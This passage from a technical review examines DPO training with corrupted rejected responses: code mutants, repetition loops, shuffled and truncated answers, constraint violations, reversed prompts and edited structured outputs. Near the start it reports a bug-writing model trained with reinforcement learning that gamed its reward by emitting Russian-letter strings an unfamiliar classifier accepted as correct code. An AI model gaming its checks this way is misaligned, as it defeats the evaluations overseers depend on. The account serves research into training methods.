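It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from the bugs. The chosen responses included code by DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model than the one being trained, whereas the SFT run used only the original solutions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from imitating better code. A run with the same chosen responses, but with DeepSeek-Coder's own failed programs as the rejected ones, would have shown whether the injected bugs added anything.

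### Are rule-made bugs too easy?

A 2025 student course project made the comparison that the larger studies left out. The students used rule-made Python bugs for DPO, checked that every one failed the tests, and measured how many problems the trained model solved. They suspected that rule-made bugs were too easy to spot, so they also trained a model to write subtler ones.

The students' bug writer was a language model that received a correct program and returned a damaged copy. Reinforcement learning rewarded copies that failed the tests, stayed close to the original, and were labeled correct by a second model meant to distinguish correct code from buggy code. Late in training, the bug writer began producing strings of Russian letters, which the second model had never seen and accepted as correct code. The students used a version of the bug writer from before this happened.

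They then trained a model with half a billion parameters on MBPP problems and tested it on others:

| Training | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5 |
| SFT on correct programs | 35.3 |
| DPO with rule-made bugs | 41.5 |
| DPO with model-written bugs | 42.0 |

Training on the harder bugs scored half a point higher than training on the rule-made ones, a difference of two or three problems in a test set of about 500. On this evidence, the harder bugs weren't worth the extra effort. The 5-point gain from rule-made bugs is more interesting, but it comes from one small model, and the students say they had little computing power for tuning.

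The students drew one of 13 rules at random for each program and drew again if the result still passed. Of the resulting 385 bugs, 136 made the program wait for input, loop forever or sleep. Only nine reversed a comparison, changed an arithmetic operator or shifted a range by one. Many short programs have no comparison to reverse, but adding an endless loop to any program makes it fail.

Models seldom put an endless loop at the top of a function by accident, so the improvement probably didn't come from learning to avoid these particular bugs. The experiment can't show where it did come from. The model-written bugs weren't very subtle either. Many were commented-out lines or misspelt variable names, and one was a stray bracket. They were harder only in that they looked more like the original text.

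### Bugs from debugging

Developers can collect bugs while a model debugs its own code instead of inventing them. In *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write programs and tests, then revise each failing program until it passed. They used the final version as the chosen response and a random earlier version as the rejected one. They then removed pairs that differed only in comments, names or layout, which left 59,000. The bugs are natural errors, but they came from GPT-4o rather than the models being trained.

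These pairs are much like mutant pairs, since a fix often changes only a few lines, and this makes the results for ordinary DPO worrying. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved across nine test settings. Target-DPO, the researchers' proposed method, counts the whole chosen response but only the changed lines of the rejected one.

| Model | Before | DPO | Target-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
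| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 45.5 | 45.5 | 48.8 |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B | 49.3 | 47.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 43.9 | 41.1 | 55.3 |

Ordinary DPO did not improve any of the three models on average, even though the errors were real and each rejected response closely resembled the correct one. A near-copy with one real error is therefore not guaranteed to be a useful rejected response.

Wu and colleagues attribute the problem to the text that the two programs share. The shared code before the first difference can't be the cause, because it cancels out in the loss. The shared code after that point is a more likely cause, and Target-DPO removes the penalty on it.

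It also teaches the model to imitate the text the two responses share, because only the chosen response's copy of that text still counts. Imitation alone is unlikely to explain the results, because adding an imitation term to ordinary DPO left Qwen2.5-Coder's average almost unchanged, at 41.4. The combination of the two effects seems to matter, which fits the word-problem experiments by Deshmukh and colleagues, where counting only edited tokens helped once the model also imitated correct solutions.

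Wu and colleagues didn't train on mutants, so their study doesn't show that debugging produces better rejected responses than rules do. But Target-DPO would be easy to use with mutants. A mutation tool records exactly which line it changed, so there would be no need to compare two versions of each program to find the changes, as Wu and colleagues had to.

### Do mutants resemble real bugs?

Software testers have studied whether injected bugs resemble real ones for decades, because a test suite that catches only unrealistic bugs isn't much use. They usually assume that competent programmers write almost correct code, so a small edit can imitate a typical mistake.

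Stein, Herbold and colleagues (2021), in *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis*, tested whether mutation could recreate real bugs exactly. They used Defects4J, a collection of bugs from open-source Java projects and their fixes. Starting from the fixed version of each file, they searched for a chain of mutations that led back to the buggy one. With 11 standard operators they succeeded for 14 of 471 files, or 3%. Adding five more operators, including one that replaces any name with another, raised the total to 27 files.

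Exact reproduction is a strict standard, since a mutant can be realistic without matching any recorded bug. The reasons for failure are more informative than the percentage. Real bugs often contain a call to the wrong function or a block that shouldn't be there, and simple rules can't reliably reproduce the call a programmer would have inserted by mistake out of the many possible ones.

With the larger set of mutation operators, Stein and colleagues counted 1,603 removed function calls and 254 replaced names in the chains of mutations they found. More familiar mutations were rare, with only seven changes such as `>` to `>=` and three changes of arithmetic operator. Part of this imbalance arises because deleting anything absent from the buggy version registered as progress in the search. Even so, a dataset made mainly by changing comparison and arithmetic operators would miss most of what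 went wrong in these projects. It would also usually contain one edit per program, whereas Stein and colleagues estimate that only about 40% of the bugs would need four mutations or fewer.

Bugs that use a wrong name are easier to imitate. In *Tailored Mutants Fit Bugs Better*, Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2016) designed mutation operators that replace a name with another of the same type available at that point in the program, or a fixed value with one from elsewhere in the same project. They measured coupling, meaning that tests good enough to catch the mutants also catch the real bug. Together with the traditional operators, the new ones covered 80% of 253 real bugs, 14% more bugs than the traditional operators alone, but this required about four times as many mutants.

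Coupling is a property of tests, so a mutant can be coupled to a bug without looking like it. In preference training, the mutant's text matters more, and this affects which mutants a developer should pick. Allamanis and colleagues prioritized mutants that a simple statistical model of code considered improbable, because improbable code is more often buggy. In DPO that could easily backfire, because a wrong name that the model would almost never write is like the random 9 in the multiplication example.

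Another approach is to count real errors before injecting bugs. *What Bugs Do Prolog Students Write?* does this for its Prolog mutants, using 200 corrections by students. In 16,000 mutants, the shares of most bug types were within 2 percentage points of those in the student data.

The main exception was the cut, a Prolog operator that stops the search for further solutions. Misused cuts made up 6.9% of the students' bugs but 1.3% of the mutants. Adding or removing a cut often left the test results unchanged, so the filter removed those mutants, though some may have been the subtle bugs that a developer most wants to keep.

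Matching the frequencies doesn't make each bug realistic, either. An automatic synthesizer wrote any new code an operator needed. In one program, it added the condition `[] < V0`, which no student would write because it checks whether an empty list is less than a variable that appears nowhere else. In a preference dataset, such a condition would be an obvious sign that the response had been corrupted.

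A language model can write more natural code than a synthesizer. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that looks up real bugs and gives them to a model as examples for new mutants. With these examples, 7-billion-parameter models matched or beat GPT-4o at generating mutants. But such a system is much less simple than a rule, because it needs a collection of real bugs as well as a model.

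All these comparisons use bugs written by people, but preference training is meant to reduce the bugs a model writes. Ye and colleagues compared the types of error in their dataset with those in programs by the model they were about to train, and found considerable overlap. This suggests that mutations written by DeepSeek-R1 resemble that model's own errors, but it is little evidence about whether mutations made by rule do.

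A less encouraging result comes from *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's internal representation that separates correct programs from incorrect ones. Hoping for a cleaner signal, they used pairs of programs that differed only in one bug, which they introduced with 20 mutation operators. On BigCodeBench, a benchmark of tasks that use software libraries, the direction distinguished programs from their mutated versions with high accuracy, but this did not carry over to picking the correct program from the benchmark's own candidate solutions.

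Ribeiro and colleagues only examined the models' internal values and did no preference training. But if DPO relies on the same difference between a program and its mutant, the loss could fall considerably while the model keeps writing its usual bugs.

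## Training experiments with shuffled, truncated and repeated text

Injected bugs often differ from the bugs that models write. Repetition suits corruption rules better, because models get stuck in loops and a short program can produce the same loops. It is also the only kind of damaged prose that researchers have clearly tested as a rejected response. Nobody seems to have used shuffled prose that way in DPO, so the evidence on shuffling comes from older training methods. The arguments for and against truncation are mostly algebraic.

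### New repetitions at every training step

Seo and colleagues trained a diffusion language model not to repeat itself. Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion language model starts with a window of blank positions (1,024 in this study) and fills in several at a time in any order. When it fills a position far from any existing text, it has little context, so it tends to produce a very common word or copy one from the prompt. For the prompt "Q: Who is Abraham Lincoln? A:", the model's top candidates included "Question" and "Answer".

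Their method, R2FT, is a short training stage after SFT. At every step, a rule makes new rejected responses:

1. Pick a random point in the answer and keep everything before it.
2. Copy the last few tokens before that point.
3. Repeat them for a random length.

For example, "Otters sleep on their backs and sometimes hold hands" might become "Otters sleep on their backs their backs their backs". If the loop begins at the start of the answer, the rule repeats the end of the question, which is close to what the model does naturally. The location and wording of the loop vary, so the model can't succeed by learning to avoid one phrase.

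Let $a(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/|y|$ be the average log-probability per token, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $x$ includes the text that the rule kept. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R2FT}}=-\gamma\,a(y_w)-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,a(y_w)-\beta\,a(y_l)\bigr)$$

The first term is ordinary imitation of the correct answer, with a small weight ($\gamma=0.1$, against $\beta=1$). The second resembles DPO without a reference model. It uses averages, so a long loop doesn't count for more than a short one.

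Seo and colleagues tested the method on models with 180 million and 8 billion parameters. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers with those of a baseline system. Random sampling can pick any word for any position, block decoding fills the window in sections from left to right, and convolutional decoding, which the team also introduced, favours positions near existing text.

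| Model and decoding | SFT | SFT and R2FT |
|---|---|---|
| 180M, random sampling | 32.2 | 23.3 |
| 180M, block | 14.5 | 37.5 |
| 180M, convolutional | 46.3 | 46.9 |
| 8B, random sampling | 31.7 | 45.0 |
| 8B, block | 16.1 | 17.0 |
| 8B, convolutional | 43.8 | 56.0 |

Training against rule-made loops can clearly help, but the effect varied with model size and decoding method. With block decoding, the small model improved enormously and the large one hardly at all. With random sampling, the large model improved but the small one got worse, possibly because R2FT also made common words such as "the" less likely, since the repeated phrases often contain them. Seo and colleagues count this as a benefit because the model had overused such words, but a model that samples from its whole vocabulary may then pick irrelevant words more often.

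With convolutional decoding, the small model's unadjusted win rate rose from 42.2 to 45.9, but its length-adjusted win rate rose by only 0.6 points, so most of the unadjusted gain may come from longer answers.

Extra imitation is unlikely to explain the larger gains, because the small model had already gone through the SFT data about 33 times and had stopped improving, and R2FT took only 200 to 300 steps. Penalising repeated and common words during generation takes less compute, but it gave the small model a score of 28.9, lower than random sampling without the penalty.

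R2FT, which trains a model not to repeat itself, changed the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school word problems by one point or less with each of the three decoding methods.

### Repeated lines in DPO

Wang, Zou and Min (2025) used DPO itself in *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*. Their company's system explains banking software, and its model sometimes kept repeating a business rule, the name of a method (a named piece of code) or the closing line of a diagram. They wrote rejected responses in which one such line appears 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. The table gives the percentage of test cases in which the model still looped.

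| Copies in the rejected response | Business rules | Method names | Diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 13–30 | 60 | 45 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixture | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Two copies were nearly enough. This makes sense, because a model that avoids the first repetition never reaches the second. The apparent advantage of more copies is one or two cases at most, since each test had only 25 to 30. (A rate of 2% would be half a case, which the paper doesn't explain.)

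The method names isolate repetition best. In the published example, the chosen response lists five names, and the rejected one repeats the fourth and leaves out the fifth. In the other two examples, the responses differ in more than repetition. The rejected business rules, for instance, are much more detailed before the loop begins, so the model could have learned to write shorter summaries, where a loop has fewer chances to start. The results cover only repetition and processing time, so they don't show whether the new answers left anything out.

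Wang and colleagues also eliminated the loops without training. They used beam search, which tracks several candidate texts at once instead of always choosing the most likely next token, and stopped it as soon as it had five finished candidates. This took about 19% more time and five times the memory for stored context.

Developers can also collect repetitive answers that models produced on their own. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes searching an archive of model answers for repeated passages and reports that DPO on about 7,000 of the resulting pairs significantly reduced repetition. Generating repetition by rule is more convenient for a new model with no archive, but no one seems to have compared the two sources on the same model.

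### Shuffled and substituted sentences

Researchers have long used shuffled text to train programs that score coherence, but they have more rarely used it to train text generators. In *Long Text Generation by Modeling Sentence-Level and Discourse-Level Coherence*, Guan, Mao and colleagues (2021) trained BART, an early text generator, on passages from books and an equal number of damaged passages, made by shuffling the sentences, repeating one, or replacing one with a sentence from another text.

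The resulting model, HINT, learned to predict the next word only from the undamaged text. It used the damaged text for two side tasks: judging whether two sentences were in the right order and estimating how similar they were in meaning. Unlike DPO, this training never directly lowered the probability of a damaged passage.

Annotators then compared 200 short stories by HINT with stories by other models. They judged HINT's story more coherent than ordinary BART's in 54.5% of cases and less coherent in 11%. A fairer comparison was with a version of BART that had the same amount of extra training on the same books. Annotators judged HINT's story more coherent in 47.5% of those cases and less coherent in 21.5%. This BART's extra training included putting shuffled sentences back in order, so exposure to shuffled text alone doesn't explain HINT's advantage.

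Guan and colleagues also measured each model's perplexity on stories containing various errors. Perplexity is higher for text to which a model assigns a lower probability. On stories with repetitive content, it was 14.7 for HINT and 14.1 for BART, a small but statistically significant difference. On stories with events in the wrong order, it was 13.2 for HINT and 13.0 for BART, a difference that could be due to chance. So readers found the stories more coherent after training on shuffled sentences, but the training did not clearly teach the model to detect events in the wrong order.

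A year later, Son, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Write with Coherence from Negative Examples*, trained a model to continue stories. The model represents a story and its ending as a list of numbers. Training moved the representation of the model's own ending towards that of the correct ending and away from that of a wrong one. For one dataset, they followed a simple rule and took the wrong endings from other stories, while the other dataset already included wrong endings.

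In a survey of 107 people, respondents preferred these continuations on both datasets to those from ordinary training and from a method that penalises repeated phrases. The random endings were easy to spot (three people identified 87 of 90), so wrong endings evidently don't need to be subtle to be useful. But one preferred continuation, about a woman dealing cards, was "she puts the cards in the cards", and the models were weak by current standards.

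*Self-supervised Preference Optimization* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) added a side task to DPO training on ordinary preference pairs. A rule removed one to five key phrases from the model's internal representation of an answer, and a small classifier had to predict how many were missing. The side task raised the win rate by 2.2 to 5.8 points in all 24 comparisons, which covered DPO and two related losses on four models and two datasets. This suggests that a model can benefit from incomplete text, but the experiments did not use any of the damaged answers as rejected responses.

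Shuffling an answer's sentences mostly changes how likely the first few words of each moved sentence are. If a shuffled paragraph begins "Farmers can therefore help by sowing late clover", the word "therefore" is surprising, but once the sentence has started, "clover" is about as likely as it would be in the right place. DPO could then widen the margin between the original and shuffled answers by adjusting the probabilities of connectives and pronouns. Mim and colleagues suspected that their essay scorer did something similar.

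Sentence order may also have little effect on the probabilities that DPO uses. *Reasoning or Fluency?* (2026) describes using a model's confidence to choose among several answers to the same question. Shuffling the sentences of each answer first did not consistently make the choices worse. If order does have little effect, shuffled pairs would differ in a way that the model's probabilities barely reflect, but training on them might not change that.

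### Cutting an answer short

Truncation is the only rule in this group whose effect can mostly be derived algebraically. If the truncated response has no end marker, training only teaches the model to imitate the missing ending, as with the mathematical solutions that Kim and colleagues cut short.

An end marker adds a second term to the margin. Call the part that the rule keeps $p$, the missing ending $t$ and the end marker $e$, and write $\rho(\cdot\mid p)$ for the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, given the prompt and $p$. Then

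$$m=\beta\bigl[\log\rho(te\mid p)-\log\rho(e\mid p)\bigr]$$

The second term penalises stopping at the cut. A developer may include this term by accident if the training software adds an end marker to every response. *Q-Reflector* (2026), for example, describes a DPO setup that counts the end marker as part of each response and excludes truncated answers.

Suppose a user asks how to set an alarm clock:

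> Hold the set button for five seconds. Turn the dial to the right hour. Press set again to save.

The rule removes the last sentence and adds an end marker. Suppose the model originally had a 20% chance of stopping there. It can cut that chance a hundredfold and scale up every other continuation in proportion. With $\beta$ at 0.2, this raises the margin to 0.97 and lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.32. Every possible next word, correct or wrong, is now 25% more likely, so the model has learned to continue without learning which word is correct.

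A mid-sentence cut is even less useful. A model might stop after "Turn the dial to" once in a million times, and reducing that to once in a hundred million would lower the loss almost as much without visibly changing its answers.

#### Length or completeness?

The chosen response is longer than its truncated copy in every pair, so a model can learn either to check whether it has finished the instructions or simply to stop later. DPO does make the correctly placed end marker in the chosen response more likely, but that marker also comes later than the one in the rejected response, which is consistent with both lessons.

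Models also readily pick up length when the chosen response is the shorter one. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024) describes training a reasoning model to be brief. When the chosen response was the shortest one sampled, the model used 1,872 tokens per answer and got 92.4% right. Cutting the chosen response off after its first correct solution instead gave 1,016 tokens per answer and 91.0% accuracy.

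DPO can also interfere with stopping unintentionally. In *TD-DPO* (2026), a study of autism therapy dialogue, a model trained with ordinary DPO gave the end marker a lower probability after a complete answer than the SFT model did. Truncated pairs act on that marker directly, so it makes sense to check for rambling answers when using them.

Seo and colleagues placed an end marker at a random point in their rejected responses to teach the model not to stop mid-answer. The model's answers stayed about as long as they were after SFT. This is reassuring, but the rejected responses also contained loops, and the study doesn't isolate the marker's effect.

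A rejected response of the same length would remove the ambiguity. For the alarm clock, the rule could replace the last sentence with "The dial is on the left side." If $u$ is the replacement, the margin becomes

$$m=\beta\bigl[\log\rho(te\mid p)-\log\rho(ue\mid p)\bigr]$$

Both responses now end at about the same point, so stopping later doesn't help. Hossain and Karmaker kept their rejected extractions close in size to the correct ones for the same reason. The model has to prefer the sentence that completes the instructions to one that doesn't, though it could still learn to recognise the replacement sentences if they all came from a small stock. A developer could also add pairs in which the rejected response is a complete answer followed by padding, so that the longer response is sometimes the rejected one.

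A model can also write incomplete answers. *PA-RAG* (2024) describes removing some of the documents a model needs for its answer, then keeping the responses that are incomplete. These responses end naturally, though they may still be shorter than the chosen ones.

#### Dividing by length

Adjusting the loss for length seems like a simpler solution. *SteadyThought* (2026) explains that DPO sums contributions from every token, which makes it sensitive to differences in length. SimPO, a variant without a reference model, instead averages log-probability over tokens, as R2FT does.

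With truncated responses, though, averaging creates a new problem because the shared text no longer cancels. Leave out the end markers, and let $a_p$ and $a_t$ be the average log-probabilities of the kept part and the missing ending. The difference between the two responses is then

$$\beta\,\bigl[a(y_w)-a(y_l)\bigr]=\beta\,\frac{|t|}{|p|+|t|}\,(a_t-a_p)$$

When the loss compares the average log-probability per token of the full and truncated answers, the model can widen the gap by making the ending more predictable or the beginning less predictable. If a rule cuts a 300-token answer to 200 tokens, training lowers the probability of each token in the good beginning half as strongly as it raises the probability of each token in the ending. Developers who want to use truncated responses should avoid this kind of loss.

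### What a late cut can teach

With truncated pairs, a model learns directly only from the end of an answer, but DPO seems to usually have the most effect at the beginning.

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) truncated both responses in ordinary preference pairs and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on what was left. These are the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

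| Share of each response kept | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No DPO | 21.5 |
| 100% | 24.9 |
| 50% | 25.2 |
| 40% | 24.9 |
| 33% | 23.5 |
| 25% | 21.1 |

Discarding the second half of every response made no noticeable difference. In a separate comparison, a DPO-trained model's next-token probabilities differed most from its reference model's near the start of an answer. Reward models showed a similar pattern even when people had written the responses. Accuracy was 70.6% with half of each response and 70.1% with full responses.

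*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) also reports that preference training changes early tokens most. It explains that later in a response, the model has plenty of context and already predicts the next token with up to 90% accuracy. Under the formula from Dutulescu and colleagues, a token with a probability of 0.9 gets a push of only 0.2, compared with 1.0 for a token with a probability of 0.5. If a rule removes the last tenth of an answer and adds no end marker, DPO can therefore only make a few already likely tokens slightly more likely.

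However, these findings don't prove that late differences are unimportant. In ordinary pairs, the two responses usually differ from the first sentence, so DPO can widen the margin there without relying much on later text. Qi and colleagues warn that training on truncated data may improve scores without bringing a model closer to what people want. A win rate for general chat is also weak evidence of whether a model omits the last step of a set of instructions. When the beginnings are identical, the model can learn only from the endings, which may be what a developer wants if the model tends to leave things out.

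Cutting the answer earlier gives the model more to learn from, but the training becomes more like ordinary imitation. If the rule cuts before the first word and adds no end marker, the rejected response is empty and DPO becomes a weighted form of SFT on the whole answer.

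## Training experiments with instruction violations and structured outputs

An answer that breaks an instruction may be wrong only for that prompt, whereas a looping answer is bad for any prompt. Editing only the answer can easily teach the model something other than how the answer relates to the prompt, and several research groups have changed the prompt instead. Editing the answer works better for structured outputs, such as lists of labelled phrases, because a rule can make the content wrong while keeping the format valid.

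### Breaking exactly one constraint

Suppose a user asks why bread rises and sets three constraints that a program can check: fewer than 25 words, the word "yeast" and no commas. This answer complies:

> Yeast eats sugar in the dough and this gives off gas. The gas forms bubbles that stretch the dough.

A corruption rule edits the answer, runs all three checks and keeps the result if exactly one fails. Each of these edits qualifies:

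| Edit | Words | Contains "yeast" | No commas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | Yes | Yes |
| Add "This takes about an hour in a warm kitchen." | 28 | Yes | Yes |
| Put a comma after the first "dough" | 19 | Yes | No |
| Delete "Yeast" | 18 | No | Yes |
| Replace "Yeast" with "A fungus" | 20 | No | Yes |

Deleting "Yeast" makes the answer begin "Eats sugar in the dough", which has no subject. The rejected response now lacks a keyword and is also ungrammatical, and DPO rewards the model for learning either difference. As with other errors that models hardly ever make, the model could lower the loss by making ungrammatical sentences even rarer, while still leaving required words out of fluent ones. The three checks can't catch this problem because none of them tests grammar.

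Replacing "Yeast" with "A fungus" keeps the sentence fluent, but the pair could still teach the model to say "yeast" whenever it writes about bread. To prevent this, a developer can reuse both answers with a second prompt that forbids the word, and swap the labels. A general preference for "yeast" then fits only one of the two pairs. If the rule instead deleted "Yeast", a general dislike of broken sentences would also fit only one pair, but the second pair would train the model to write a sentence without a subject when the prompt forbids the word. Swapping the labels therefore works best when both answers are well written.

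### Reversing the prompt

*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method on this kind of swap. The method uses answers sampled from the model itself and is meant to fix a problem with pairing them. Suppose a prompt has six constraints, A to F, and one answer satisfies A, B, C and D while another satisfies D, E and F. Ordinary preference data favours the first answer because it satisfies more constraints, so training on the pair also teaches the model that breaking E and F is good.

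If one answer satisfies constraints A, B, C and D and another satisfies D, E and F, Reverse Preference Optimization (RPO) keeps both answers and has a language model rewrite E and F as their opposites. For instance, "fewer than 200 words" becomes "at least 200 words". The first answer then satisfies all six constraints and is chosen, while the second satisfies only D and is rejected. RPO also makes a second pair by reversing A, B and C instead, so that the second answer is chosen.

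The loss adds one term to the DPO loss. If the two answers differ on $g$ constraints, the loss is $-\log\sigma(m-\gamma g)$, where $m$ is the margin and $\gamma$ is a small positive number, so pairs that differ on more constraints need a larger margin to reach the same loss.

The table shows average scores on two benchmarks. SysBench tests whether a model keeps following its initial instructions over a five-turn conversation, and Multi-IF extends IFEval to three turns.

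| Model | SysBench: before | DPO | RPO | Multi-IF: before | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1 | 62.5 | 67.1 | 66.6 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 70.6 | 77.8 | 75.6 | 75.9 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 59.5 | 63.1 | 63.2 | 63.1 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.6 | 75.8 | 77.0 | 75.2 | 76.1 | 78.4 |

RPO beat DPO in all eight comparisons, but it also trained on about four times as many pairs, since almost any two answers can form a pair. When Huang and colleagues gave both methods the same number of pairs, RPO still led on SysBench with the smaller Llama model, by 3.7 points with 5,000 pairs, 2.1 with 15,000 and 4.6 with 20,000. RPO's advantage therefore doesn't come only from having more pairs, though its size is uncertain.

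Some of the gain comes from the added term rather than from reversing constraints. With $\gamma$ set to zero, the smaller Llama model scored 65.5 on SysBench, so reversal alone accounts for roughly 2.9 of the 4.6 points gained. For the smaller Qwen model, reversal accounts for about 2.1 of the 3.6 points.

Huang and colleagues also trained the smaller Llama model on three sets of 5,000 pairs, grouped by how many constraints separated the answers. The average SysBench score was 63.4 when the answers differed on one constraint, 65.8 when they differed on two and 65.7 when they differed on three or more. The lower score for one constraint may be due to errors in judging. The judge was a language model, and Huang and colleagues suggest that its occasional mistakes do more harm when the answers are close. If the answers differ on only one constraint, a single wrong judgement can make the labels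 meaningless. Edits that break exactly one constraint might therefore do better with programmed checks, since a program that counts words doesn't make this mistake.

Rule-based corruption also needs a compliant answer to start from. For prompts with five or more constraints, sampling five answers from the smaller Llama model produced a usable pair with a fully compliant chosen response only 23% of the time. Having GPT-4o-mini revise the best answer raised this to 28%. RPO avoids this problem by changing the prompt to fit the answer.

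Reversing a constraint can also fail. In a manual check of 500 reversed constraints, 85.2% were perfect, 4.0% had acceptable flaws, 8.4% were bad, and 2.4% had no opposite (such as "The target audience is high school girls"). One bad reversal turned "Replies must end with an exclamation mark" into "Replies must end with a period". An answer that ends with a question mark breaks both versions, but the method would treat it as perfect.

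### Two prompts in one loss

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, had already combined two prompts and two answers in a single loss. They call the method input-output preference optimization. Two prompts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, differ slightly in their constraints, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are answers that fit them. If $r(x,y)$ is the implicit reward of answer $y$ after prompt $x$, their margin simplifies to

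$$m=\bigl[r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_1,y_2)\bigr]+\bigl[r(x_2,y_2)-r(x_2,y_1)\bigr]$$

Suppose $y_2$ is badly written and the model learns to give it 3 points less reward after either prompt. The first bracket rises by 3, the second falls by 3, and the margin stays the same. The model therefore can't lower this loss by learning a preference that ignores the prompt. RPO protects against this less strongly because its mirrored pairs have separate losses. If their margins are equal, such a preference raises one loss by at least as much as it lowers the other.

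Zhang and colleagues report average gains over DPO of 2.18% on their own benchmark and 2.83% on three other benchmarks. The gains over SFT are larger, at 8.15% and 5.91%. Huang and colleagues object that the method needs two fully compliant answers, which are hard to get for long lists of constraints.

The second prompt can differ from the first without demanding the exact opposite. In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrites one constraint at a time to control how the answers allowed by the new prompt overlap with those allowed by the original. If the original limit is "at most 50 words", a new limit of "at most 100 words" allows every old answer and more, "between 40 and 80 words" allows some of the old answers, and "more than 50 words" allows none. With the 40-to-80-word limit, a 45-word answer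 is correct for both prompts, and the model being trained can learn to prefer it to an 80-word answer under the original prompt.

This study used only constraints that code can check, each with its own checking program. A language model wrote the programs, and the researchers kept only those that got at least five of six test cases right. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on 12,000 pairs derived from IFEval prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the model met every constraint.

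| Preference pairs | IFEval | IFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 26.5 | 50.9 |
| Passing and failing answers, prompts unchanged | 75.7 | 24.8 | 46.2 |
| Related prompts | 90.7 | 32.0 | 55.4 |

The gain on IFEval is by far the largest, probably because the training prompts came from the same benchmark, though the 108 test prompts were held out from training. The smaller gains on IFBench and FollowBench are better evidence that the model learned to follow instructions more generally. Training on ordinary pairs of passing and failing answers lowered the scores on both of these benchmarks.

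These results suggest that comparing prompts is a good way to teach instruction following. They don't show whether violations made by editing compliant answers would work, because none of the three methods creates them that way.

### Wrong answers after correct reasoning

A structured output has separate fields for separate decisions, so a rule can change one decision while keeping the output valid and fluent. Riyazat, Lelo and colleagues (2026), in *MARD*, used such edits to train a 7-billion-parameter model that predicts how two drugs interact. The model receives facts about both drugs and writes several reasoning steps. It then fills in a final-answer block, which includes one of seven mechanism families, a more specific subtype and the direction of the effect.

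In one typical failure, the model correctly reasoned that voriconazole, an antifungal, slows the breakdown of axitinib, a cancer drug. This interaction belongs to the metabolism family, but the model's final answer put it in the "adverse risk" family, the largest in the data.

After SFT, the researchers audited the model's errors and wrote rules to reproduce four recurring kinds. The rules replace the correct family with adverse risk or with another family, change the subtype, or reverse the direction. They edit only the final-answer block and leave the reasoning unchanged.

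Editing only the answer removes differences in style and length. The edited answer contradicts the reasoning before it, but here the contradiction is part of the natural error and not just an artifact of the rule. When the identical reasoning comes first, it cancels out in the DPO loss, so these pairs directly train only the choice of labels.

The table shows results on the validation set. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the precision and completeness of the predictions, weighting each family equally.

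| Training | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| SFT | 0.651 |
| SFT and DPO, all four edits | 0.797 |
| Without swaps to adverse risk | 0.776 |
| Without swaps to another family | 0.748 |
| Without subtype changes | 0.781 |
| Without reversed directions | 0.785 |

Every kind of edit seems to help, and swaps to another family help most. But the data also contained pairs that teach the model to give the same prediction when the prompt lists the drugs in reverse order. The paper doesn't give the share of edited pairs, and no run removed all four kinds of edit at once, so it's unclear how much of the 0.146 gain comes from the edits.

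The weighting of the pairs makes this harder to judge. Riyazat and colleagues multiplied each pair's loss by the difference between the two responses' reward model scores, and DPO reached only 0.727 without these weights. The reward model scores reasoning steps, which are identical within each edited pair, so the formula, taken literally, gives all of these pairs a weight of zero. That can't be quite what happened, since removing these pairs lowered the score, but the paper doesn't explain it.

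The model did much worse on held-out drug pairs, with a macro-F1 of 0.533 even on a random split of the data. One table gives 0.527 as the score before DPO on that split, which would make the gain from DPO only 0.006. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.527 as the score after DPO, so the held-out gain is unknown.

It is also unclear whether the targeted errors became rarer, because there is no matching count from before DPO. Among 1,000 held-out failures after DPO, 21.5% confused families, 18.2% wrongly chose adverse risk and 8.1% reversed the direction, so nearly half were of kinds that the edits had targeted.

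### Edits based on a table of confusions

Fodeh and colleagues also imitated a model's own errors, but used measured frequencies to choose which wrong label to insert. They worked on two extraction tasks. In PV-Miner, the model labels phrases in messages between patients and care providers. In SciERC, it finds technical terms in scientific text, the relations between them, and phrases that refer to the same thing (coreference).

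One rule replaces correct labels with wrong ones, roughly in proportion to how often the SFT model confused them on validation data. If the model had called a method a task 30 times and a metric 10 times, the rule would replace "method" with "task" about three times as often as with "metric". The rule also targets commonly confused labels more often. Other edits delete a correct record, insert an unsupported one, or change a link between records.

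In one of their examples, the text is "GraphParser improves parsing. GraphParser is effective." The correct output lists GraphParser as a method used for parsing. A link edit reverses the relation, so parsing is listed as used for GraphParser. An insertion adds "effective" as a metric. Both corrupted outputs are still valid JSON, a standard text format for structured data, and use only permitted labels.

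Rules generated 60% of the preference pairs, and experts supplied the other 40% from ambiguous cases they had met while annotating. The table shows the average change in F1 (on a 0 to 100 scale) relative to SFT across six models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. TAB-PO is the researchers' own method.

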